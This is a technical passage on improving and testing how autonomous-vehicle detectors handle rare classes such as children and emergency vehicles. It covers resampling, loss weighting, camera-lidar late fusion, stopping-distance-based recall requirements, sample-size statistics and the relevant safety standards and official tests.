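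Ahmed and colleagues credit the gain to G because resampling by rarity alone gave the same mAP as no resampling, to four decimal places, with both random seeds. Two different samplers would hardly ever produce identical scores, so the rarity-only version may not have been working in those runs. If so, part of the gain could come from ordinary resampling.

Repeating a class's examples works less reliably when the class has very few. On KITTI, which has 734 cyclists in 514 training frames, the effect of repetition on cyclist AP ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 2.7 across three seeds. The same risk applies to "child" in nuScenes, where many of the 2,066 boxes show the same children.

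Resampling also makes rare objects look more frequent than they are, which leads to false alarms. Peri and colleagues removed the extra rare examples for the last five of 20 training epochs. CenterPoint's score on rare classes rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but its score on common classes fell from 77.1 to 73.8. Two other detectors lost accuracy on both rare and common classes, so this schedule needs testing on each detector.

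### Pasted and generated objects

Copy-paste takes a labelled object from one scene and inserts it into another, which changes the object's background but not its appearance. Ma and colleagues note that a well-known combination of resampling and pasting helps moderately common classes, such as bicycles, much more than the rarest ones, such as strollers and debris.

Generated objects can add variety. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, build matching camera and lidar data in four steps:

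1. A vision-language model describes a subtype, such as an excavator, and gives its usual size.
2. An image generator paints the object into a real street scene.
3. A vision-language model rejects objects of the wrong type, at an implausible scale or with visible flaws.
4. A depth model turns the painted object into lidar points, and the software rejects it if its dimensions are more than 50% off.

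Between 71% and 77% of the nuScenes candidates passed both checks, depending on the models used. With BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, bicycle AP rose from 54.0 to between 58.8 and 60.3, and accuracy on the common classes stayed about the same. The checks mattered more for CenterPoint, which uses only lidar. In one version, its bicycle AP was 59.8 with both checks and 56.1 without them, and adding unchecked objects gave worse overall results than pasting in real ones. Generating and checking one candidate takes about 4 seconds on a data-centre card, so processing all 550,000 on a single card would take more than three weeks without batching.

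Adding generated objects to training images may do little to improve detection of distant children, who appear small in the image. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) compared several ways of adding objects to nuImages and found that none of them changed accuracy on small objects much. The methods that could add extra rare objects did best overall. On another dataset, a method that pasted varied objects at random places did better on trains, an extremely rare class, than the study's own method, which chose realistic places. For the rarest classes, varied objects may therefore matter more than realistic placement.

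The evidence for training on synthetic children is indirect. Lee and colleagues added only construction vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles. They left emergency vehicles out of their tests on Lyft, another driving dataset, because its validation data contains just one. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) simulates groups of pedestrians, but it is meant for predicting whether they will cross the road. A simulator makes it easy to choose how many children appear, but the team still has to test the detector on real children. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes earlier synthetic road users as useful for training but still distinguishable from real images. A network can learn those differences instead of what children look like.

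### When common classes dominate the loss

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. The focal loss, a standard choice for detectors, gives less weight to examples the network already gets right:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the score for the correct class and γ is usually 2. With γ = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary log loss. The formula omits a constant factor that doesn't affect the comparison between classes. Suppose the network gives the average adult in nuScenes a score of 0.9 and the average child 0.3.

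| | Adult | Child | Children's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled boxes | 208,240 | 2,066 | 1% |
| Log loss per box | 0.105 | 1.204 | |
| Log loss, all boxes | 21,940 | 2,487 | 10% |
| Focal loss per box | 0.00105 | 0.590 | |
| Focal loss, all boxes | 219 | 1,219 | 85% |

The focal loss shifts most of the weight to children in this example because they are harder to classify, and it would do the same for any hard group. It also gives more weight to wrong labels. If an annotator has marked an adult as a child and the network gives "child" a score of 0.05, the loss is 2.70, more than four times the loss for a real child scored at 0.3. A team should therefore check its "child" labels before giving them more weight.

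The focal loss isn't enough by itself. CenterPoint already used it in the LT3D tests and still had a child AP of 0.1.

### Giving more weight to people in danger

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) weights each pedestrian by the danger they are in. It replaces γ with γ − κ, where κ ranges from 0 for a pedestrian in no danger to 1 for one in the greatest danger. Two thirds of κ depends on how soon the car and the pedestrian could collide in the worst case, and one third on the distance between them.

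Two camera detectors were trained on nuScenes. A pedestrian counted as critical if they were within 20 m and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds. The test data contained 159 critical pedestrians, and the numbers that the detectors found are calculated from the published recall.

| Detector and loss | Critical pedestrians found | Recall, critical | AP, all pedestrians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
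| RetinaNet, focal | 140 | 88.1% | 44.1 | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 144 | 90.6% | 44.0 | 77.8% |
| FCOS, focal | 146 | 91.8% | 47.6 | 31.6% |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 151 | 95.0% | 47.4 | 32.2% |

Recall for critical pedestrians rose while AP and precision hardly changed. But the gain was only four or five people per detector, which could be chance. Recall for non-critical pedestrians fell by less than a point. Lowering γ to 1 for everyone was much worse for FCOS, cutting its recall for critical pedestrians to 83.0%.

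The formula may limit the gain. At κ = 1, it multiplies the loss by 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 10 for a person with a score of 0.9 but 1.1 for one with a score of 0.1. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to endangered people whom the network already recognises. Multiplying the loss by a fixed factor for every critical pedestrian would avoid this, but would need separate testing.

The study has no separate results for children. Because children are more likely to run into the road, a team could give them a higher κ at the same distance and measure the detector's recall on them separately.

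### Training on several label levels

When two classes look alike, a broader label that covers both lets a model learn their common features from examples of either class. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding labels such as "pedestrian" and "object" to CenterPoint's training.

Rare-class mAP rose from 3.5 to 4.3, and AP for construction workers rose from 22.2 to 25.3, but child AP stayed at 0.1. With PointPillars, an older lidar detector, rare-class mAP fell from 3.4 to 2.9, although common and medium classes improved. Broader labels take little effort to add, but they can't make up for the detail missing from lidar data.

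The benchmark ignores the broad labels after training, but a car could still use them. When "child" and "adult" both score below the threshold, the software could output a high-scoring "pedestrian" box instead of missing the person. It would need to remove the "pedestrian" box whenever a more specific box covers the same person.

### Late fusion, step by step

Late fusion gives the biggest measured improvement for rare classes. The method by Ma and colleagues has six steps:

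1. Run the lidar detector, which gives 3D boxes, and the camera detector, which gives flat boxes in the image.
2. Project each 3D box onto the camera image.
3. Pair a lidar box with a camera box if their IoU in the image is high enough.
4. Discard camera boxes without a partner. Keep lidar boxes without a partner, but multiply their scores by 0.4.
5. If the two labels in a pair differ, keep the lidar box with the camera's label and score.
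6. If the labels agree, combine the two scores.

Suppose the lidar detector labels a child "adult" with a score of 0.7, and the camera detector gives "child" a score of 0.6. Step 5 produces a 3D box labelled "child" with a score of 0.6.

The scores need calibration before step 6, because a lidar score of 0.5 and a camera score of 0.5 can mean different things. The software divides each raw score by a number chosen for that class and detector, then converts it to a value between 0 and 1. It combines the two results with

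combined score ∝ camera score × lidar score ÷ p(c)

where p(c) is another number chosen for each class. With scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and p(c) = 0.4, the result is 0.75, higher than either score alone. The formula assumes that the two detectors make independent errors for a given class, which is only roughly true. Darkness and distance can make a child hard to detect for both.

The table shows how accuracy rose as Ma and colleagues added one part at a time.

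| Parts added in order | mAP, all 18 | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| Label levels | 40.4 | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 |
| Camera detector | 48.1 | 78.8 | 52.9 | 16.9 |
| External training data | 52.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| Score calibration | 54.9 | 80.2 | 60.7 | 27.1 |
| Probabilistic fusion (step 6) | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

The camera detector accounts for 12.6 of the 25.7 points gained on rare classes, and extra camera images from nuImages account for another 6.6. These images need only 2D boxes, which are cheaper to draw than 3D boxes. Calibration and probabilistic fusion add 5.7 points, but this gain is the least certain because of the per-class tuning on validation data. Adding the parts in a different order might also change how much each contributes.

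Child AP depends heavily on the camera detector. With the same lidar detector, it was 16.7 using YOLOv7, 24.9 using DINO, 28.6 using Grounding DINO and 32.1 using Co-DINO, which the full system uses. A better camera detector is therefore a promising next step for a team that already uses late fusion, if the car's computer has enough memory and can run it fast enough.

The matching method matters just as much. Using the lidar points to place Co-DINO's boxes in 3D and matching them there gave a rare-class score of 9.3 instead of 29.2. Errors in estimated depth probably put many camera boxes too far from the lidar boxes they should have matched. A seemingly simpler design, cropping the image around each lidar box and classifying the crop, lowered mAP from 39.2 to 34.0, perhaps because the crop removes surroundings that help identify an object.

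### What late fusion can lose

Late fusion hardly harms the common classes. Car AP fell from 88.6 with CenterPoint trained on label levels to 88.5 with late fusion, while adult AP rose from 86.9 to 89.2. The camera and lidar detectors train separately, so better recognition of children in the camera images can't reduce the lidar detector's accuracy on cars.

Step 4 can still make a car miss a real person. If only the lidar detector finds someone and scores the box 0.7, the score drops to 0.28, and a car that ignores boxes scoring below 0.3 will ignore the person. The benchmark shows a small loss of this kind, with average recall for objects less than 40% visible falling from 84.1% with CenterPoint to 83.2% with late fusion. The loss could be larger in the dark, when the camera misses more people.

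In the reverse case, the camera may detect the head of a child behind a parked car while the lidar detector returns no box, and the software then discards the camera's detection. Ma and colleagues show this happening with heavily hidden cars. A safer version for road use could pass a high-confidence, camera-only detection of a child to the planner as a reason to slow down, even without an exact position.

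The sensors also have to stay aligned. A simulated rotation error of 1° lowered mAP from 57.0 to 54.3, and 4° lowered it to 51.3. At 30 m, 1° shifts a projected box by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Shifting the camera by 4 cm lowered mAP by only 0.2 points. CMT, which combines the sensors inside one network, lost just 0.1 points at 1°, although its mAP was lower throughout.

### A separate threshold for a weak class

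Detectors tend to give rare classes lower confidence scores than common ones, so using one threshold for all classes can discard many correct "child" boxes. Lowering the threshold for "child" alone keeps some of them. The example below assumes a test with 100 labelled children in 30,000 frames from one camera, or about 42 minutes at 12 frames a second.

| "Child" threshold | Children found | False "child" boxes | Precision | False boxes per hour |
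|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 10 | 85% | 14 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | 64% | 58 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 300 | 21% | 432 |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds two false boxes for each extra child found, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 26. Tracking can remove some of these boxes by waiting for a second or third detection, but this also delays the response to a real child.

The harm from a false box depends on what the box is on. A "child" box on an adult delays the car only a little, but one on a bin or a shadow can make the car brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind. The team should count these two kinds of error separately.

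A lower threshold can't help when the detector produces no box at all. It also can't replace retraining when the detector confidently labels most children as adults, though it may add a second, correct box. The team has to choose the threshold again after every training change, because resampling and reweighting both shift the scores.

### When a better average harms some classes

Data augmentation, which alters training images by cropping, resizing or recolouring them, can raise average accuracy while lowering it for particular classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8% but lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 59.1% to 53.9%.

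Cropping can make one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Part of the measured harm comes from ambiguous labels, such as separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Accepting every reasonable label for an image reduced the drop for the worst-affected classes from about 5 points to 1.

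Kirichenko and colleagues reduced cropping for the 50 classes that had gained the most false positives, such as "car" in the example with wheels. This raised accuracy on the classes that had been harmed from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. The more obvious fix, removing augmentation from the harmed classes themselves, made things worse and cut the average for the 50 worst-affected classes to 43.0%.

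These tests classified whole photographs, so the numbers don't carry over to driving detectors, but the method does. If "child" gets worse after a change in augmentation, the team should check whether "adult" is producing more false positives and, if so, adjust the augmentation of adults first. Random resizing is one possible cause, because it weakens the link between a person's height in the image and their distance.

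Colour changes are worth checking in the same way for emergency vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these changes often affect pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, and police cars differ from ordinary cars in this way. A team can train one version of the model with strong colour changes and one with mild ones, then compare how many police cars each labels "car".

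## Setting a pass mark for each class

A pass mark should be based on what the car has to do. If it has to stop for a child, it must detect the child while there is still room to stop. The basic requirement is therefore a minimum recall for each class at a given distance, measured at the confidence threshold the car uses.

### From stopping distance to recall

A car keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes:

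stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 6.9 m before the brakes act. It covers another 16.1 m while braking at 6 m/s², for a total of 23 m. The last column assumes a slippery road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Total, slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
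| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23 m | 31 m |
| 70 km/h | 9.7 m | 31.5 m | 41 m | 57 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 64.3 m | 78 m | 110 m |

These distances start at the front bumper, so a sensor mounted 2 m behind it has to detect the child at 25 m. The braking rate is an assumption that each team should replace with its own. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) defines emergency braking as a demand of at least 5 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² would lengthen the 23 m to 26 m.

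A half-second limit can leave the car only 0.15 seconds to decide and build up brake pressure. At 12 images a second, the car may wait 0.08 seconds for the next image and another 0.17 seconds if its tracker needs two more images to confirm the detection. A latency of 0.10 seconds brings the total delay to 0.35 seconds.

If the car detects the child at 20 m instead of 23 m, it is still moving at 22 km/h when it reaches the child. Detection at 15 m raises that speed to 35 km/h. If the detector meets the pass mark only up to 15 m, the team can limit the car to 39 km/h, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance.

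Published benchmarks rarely report the figure needed to check this requirement. LT3D groups all children nearer than 30 m, so a child at 5 m and a child at 29 m count toward the same result. It also reports AP instead of recall at one threshold. A team therefore has to measure recall in narrower distance bands on its own recordings.

### Responses that need more distance

The car only has to detect a person to stop for a child, even if it assigns the wrong label. It needs the correct label, and needs it sooner, to slow down early because the person is a child. Suppose the car should slow gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s², and still have room to stop. It covers 6.9 m while reacting and 30.9 m while slowing, and needs another 10 m to stop from 30 km/h, so the "child" label has to be correct by the time the child is about 48 m away.

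That distance is beyond the 40 m limit for scoring pedestrians in nuScenes. Even between 30 and 40 m, the best late-fusion detector in LT3D had a child AP of only 1.5. A team that can't meet this requirement could have the car slow down for every person near the road whose age is unclear.

An emergency vehicle blocking the lane is an obstacle, so the ordinary stopping distance applies. Giving way to one takes longer. If a car travelling at 50 km/h needs five seconds to pull over, it has to recognise an oncoming ambulance and its lights at 167 m when the ambulance is travelling at 70 km/h. For an ambulance coming from behind at the same speed, 28 m is enough because the gap closes much more slowly, and a single distance limit for "emergency vehicle" would not reflect this difference.

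### Choosing the acceptable miss rate

Stopping distance determines the range at which to measure recall. The recall required at that range depends on how often a miss would lead to a collision and how many collisions the developer and the public will accept.

Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 children in every million kilometres, and one in 10,000 of them steps into the road far enough ahead for the car to stop. With ten such events per million kilometres and a miss rate of 1%, the fleet would fail to react to one of these children every 10 million kilometres. If children who step out are also harder to detect, for example because they come from behind parked cars, these failures would be more frequent, and the team should set a separate pass mark for those children.

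All the inputs in this example are invented. A team can estimate the first input from its own recordings, but the second is hard to measure because it involves rare events. The 1% used below is therefore an example, not an established safety limit.

### Why successive frames are not independent

Misses tend to repeat from one image to the next because, at 12 images a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.2 m between images. A child has almost the same posture, size and background in consecutive images, and the same parked car may hide the same leg.

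Counting every frame as a separate test therefore overstates the evidence. A standard correction from survey statistics is

effective sample size = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per child − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if misses are independent and 1 if every frame of a child gives the same result. With 300 frames of 30 children, ten frames each, and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 37, so the 300 frames give little more information than one frame of each child would.

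Counting encounters is simpler. An encounter is one approach to one child, and the system passes if it has a confirmed detection of the child by the required distance and keeps it until the car has stopped or driven past. Five children crossing together in the same light aren't five independent encounters, so a cautious tester counts the group as one encounter and marks it as failed if the system misses any child.

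### How many encounters a claim needs

Even a detector that misses nobody in a test may have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in N independent encounters is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 ÷ N

A tester therefore needs about 300 encounters without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show one below 0.1%.

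The nuScenes validation set is much too small for such a claim. If it contains about 31 different children, as estimated earlier, finding all of them would show only that a detector's miss rate is below about 9%. With twelve emergency vehicles, the bound is 22%.

A test that allows no misses is also likely to fail a good detector. The table shows how many encounters a tester needs to demonstrate a miss rate below 1% when the test allows a few misses, and how often two detectors would pass.

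| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Passes if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Passes if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 775 | 46% | 99% |

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the requirement but would fail the shortest test almost four times in five. The team should choose the row before testing starts. If it adds encounters after each miss until the detector passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The same is true if it tunes the threshold or retrains the detector on the test encounters.

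Each combination of conditions needs its own set of encounters. Testing how well the system detects children by day and at night, both fully visible and half hidden, requires four groups, or 1,200 encounters at 300 each. If the groups were pooled, good results on the easy cases would again obscure poor results on the hard ones.

The same rule makes crash statistics a slow way to test a detector. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the fatality rate of human drivers at about one in 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet does better would take 300 million miles without a death. They argue that the data needed grows sharply as critical events become rarer, because most driving data contains almost no information about them. They recommend learning from near misses as well as crashes. Encounters with children within stopping distance are far more common than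 crashes or near misses, so a team can deliberately collect 300 of them, for example near schools. It must then report where it collected them, since the result may not hold elsewhere.

### What 71 children at night can show

The same arithmetic applies to published results, such as Faster R-CNN's 33.8% miss rate for children at night, which fits a sample of 71. Li and colleagues list 68 children in their night-only dataset, and the few others would come from the dataset that mixes day and night. The margin of error is

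1.96 × √(0.338 × 0.662 ÷ 71) = 0.11

so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%. The researchers ran every test ten times and averaged the results, but repeating a test on the same children doesn't narrow this range.

Even the lower end of that range is far above the 7.3% of adults that the same detector missed at night, so the gap between children and adults is real. The effect of darkness is less certain. The detector missed 25.0% of about 520 children by day, and the 8.8-point difference between day and night has a margin of error of nearly 12 points, so chance could explain it.

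### Weighting objects by danger

Ordinary recall counts a car speeding towards the vehicle and a car driving away from it equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi propose weighting each object by how likely it is to affect the drive. Their model assumes that both road users keep their current speed and direction, and calculates three values: the distance now, the closest distance they will reach, and the time until then. Each value becomes a score between 0 and 1:

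score = 1 − (value ÷ limit)², or 0 beyond the limit

The tester chooses the three limits. The scores then combine into one weight:

weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − path score) × (1 − time score)

Suppose the limits are 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, and two cars are 24 m away, one oncoming and one driving away. Both have a distance score of 0.36. The oncoming car will pass within 2 m in one second, so it scores 0.99 for passing distance and 0.98 for time, and its weight is almost 1. The car driving away scores 0 on both, so its weight stays at 0.36.

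Safety-weighted recall is the detected weight divided by the total weight of all real objects. Safety-weighted precision gives more weight to false alarms that look dangerous, because those make the car brake. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate a danger-weighted AP from the weighted precision and recall curves.

They tested nine detectors on the nuScenes validation set, for cars only, with 1,500 combinations of limits. When a box had to be within 0.5 m of the real car to count as a match, the detectors' ranking differed from their ranking by ordinary AP in 567 combinations. With a 4 m matching distance, it differed in 1,425. In one example with a 2 m matching distance, the detector with the highest AP fell to fourth place.

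These counts overstate the change. In that example, the top detector led the second by 0.002 in ordinary AP (0.874 against 0.872), and second and fourth place in the new ranking were 0.0002 apart. The example also comes from the settings that changed the ranks most. The measure mostly reordered detectors that were almost tied, and retraining the same network could also produce differences that small.

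The formulas have weaknesses too. One high score pushes the weight close to 1, so a parked car that the vehicle will safely pass at 3 m counts almost as much as one it is about to hit. The recall formula also weights detected objects using the detector's estimates of their position and speed. If two real objects each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one but overestimates the other's weight as 0.8, the safety-weighted recall is 0.8 instead of 0.5. For a pass mark, a tester should use the true weights throughout.

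### Does danger weighting make driving safer?

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) acknowledge in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that there is little evidence that it does. They ran two detectors on ten nuScenes recordings and gave the results to a trajectory planner. Their measure compares the path planned from the detections with the path planned from the real objects, and a score of 0 means the paths match.

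Discarding low-danger objects improved one detector's mean result from 79.0 to 43.8 (lower is better) and hardly changed the other's (4.10 to 4.08). Keeping every high-danger object, however low its confidence score, slightly worsened the first detector's result, from 79.0 to 81.4, because many of those objects didn't exist. In one scene, though, it restored a bus that the normal threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

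The researchers chose the thresholds on the same ten recordings, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. They note that the measure shows how much a path differs but not whether it is dangerous. The detector with the higher AP (0.45 against 0.32) led to far worse paths, which may be the more useful finding for a buyer. Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute the worse paths to that detector's estimates of size, direction and speed.

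### Weighting by danger or by class

The alternative is to weight by class, for example by counting each child five times. This accounts for children being more likely to run than adults, which the danger model leaves out. The model gives an adult and a child at the same place and speed the same weight, and its assumption of constant speed is weakest for children.

However, a class weight is the same for a child on the far pavement and a child in front of the bumper. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore argue for weighting pedestrians individually. They also found that their earlier measure, which used only time to collision, rated a pedestrian right next to the car as uncritical at low speed, so they added distance to the measure.

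With either kind of weight, a good result for adults can still offset a bad one for children. In the earlier pooled-recall example, where 97% of the people are adults and 3% are children, counting each child five times gives children only 13% of the total weight. The weighted recall is 88.5%, although the detector misses 60% of the children.

A tester can avoid this when setting a pass mark by choosing which objects to count based on danger, then grouping them by class. The tester includes everyone the car could reach within its stopping distance and reports results for adults and children separately. Engineers can still use a danger-weighted average to choose between detector versions that pass for every class.

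### What the safety standards require

Three standards cover the safety of perception, and none of them sets a minimum recall for any class.

ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a child against a low sun. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, set acceptance criteria, test known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers how to derive requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety goals, and how to show that the training and test data suit those requirements. A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

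UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers automated vehicles as a whole. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A recall requirement based on a stopping distance and a sample size would be part of that evidence. A supplier that follows all three standards still has to choose its own pass marks, so a buyer should ask for the figures and the reasoning behind them.

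### Official tests with child dummies

Some official tests have a fixed pass mark for the whole car's emergency braking, not for the detector alone. Three of these tests use child dummies.

| Test | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Due to apply from September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 | US law for new light vehicles |
| UN Regulation 152 | In force, with night requirements for pedestrians in preparation | Binding in countries that apply it |
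| Euro NCAP 2026 | In use, with protocol updates in July 2026 | Voluntary safety rating |

FMVSS 127 is the strictest on contact. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car must not touch the adult or child dummy in any of the specified tests, and its pedestrian braking must work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The tests cover daylight and near-total darkness, with low and high beams. The car must not brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the standard to correct an error in the test where an obstruction hides the pedestrian.

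On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for major carmakers by two years, from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

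A working group is drafting requirements for pedestrians at night for UN Regulation 152 and scheduled its fourth meeting for early November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of vehicle rules. A buyer should check which parts of the regulation a country applies. Australia's earlier national version did not apply the pedestrian tests (Australian Government, 2021), but the new version, *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, covers both pedestrians and bicycles (Australian Government, 2026).

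Euro NCAP rates new cars for consumers, and ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) calls this year's changes its biggest overhaul in more than a decade. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* specifies a child dummy with moving limbs. Test laboratories also check whether the performance carmakers claim holds up when conditions change. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) varies the pedestrian's speed and adds roadside clutter, obstructions and glare, which makes it harder to tune a car to one standard scene.

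Passing these tests is useful evidence, but it can't replace a recall requirement. A child dummy has the same shape and clothing every time, so 300 runs with it give less evidence than 300 independent encounters would. A car can also pass by braking for the dummy as an unknown obstacle, without recognising it as a child. FMVSS 127 specifies a dry track with very good grip. A car that brakes there at 9 m/s² can stop from 50 km/h in 18 m, so it could pass with a detector that reacts too late for a slippery road.

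None of the equipment listed in FMVSS 127 represents an emergency vehicle or flashing lights, so that class needs a test of its own.

### An acceptance table for three classes

The table below is for a car at 50 km/h on a dry road. The distances follow from the assumptions above, and a team should recalculate them for its own speeds and brakes. The miss rates are examples. The limit is looser for recognising an object's type than for detecting the object, because the car can still stop if only the label is wrong.

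The team fixes a confidence threshold for each class before the test, including any lower threshold chosen for "child". Every encounter count applies to each condition separately and assumes the system fails in none of the encounters. The same 3 ÷ N rule covers false alarms, so 300 hours of driving without a false alarm shows a rate below one per 100 hours.

| Requirement | Adult | Child | Emergency vehicle |
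|---|---|---|---|
| Detected under any suitable label by | 23 m | 23 m | 23 m |
| Miss rate, upper 95% bound | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Encounters needed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Type recognised by | Not required | 48 m | 167 m oncoming, 28 m from behind, including the lights |
| Type not recognised, upper 95% bound | Not required | 10% | 10% |
| Encounters needed | Not required | 30 | 30 for each direction |
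| Conditions to test separately | Day and night, visible and half hidden | Day and night, visible and half hidden | Day and night, lights on and off, each type of vehicle |
| False alarms | Less than one needless hard braking per 100 hours | Less than one needless hard braking per 100 hours | Less than one needless pull-over per 100 hours |
| If detection fails | Lower the speed limit for the car | Lower the speed limit for the car | Lower the speed limit for the car |
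| If recognition fails | Not applicable | Slow down for every person near the road | Use sirens as a second cue and test again |
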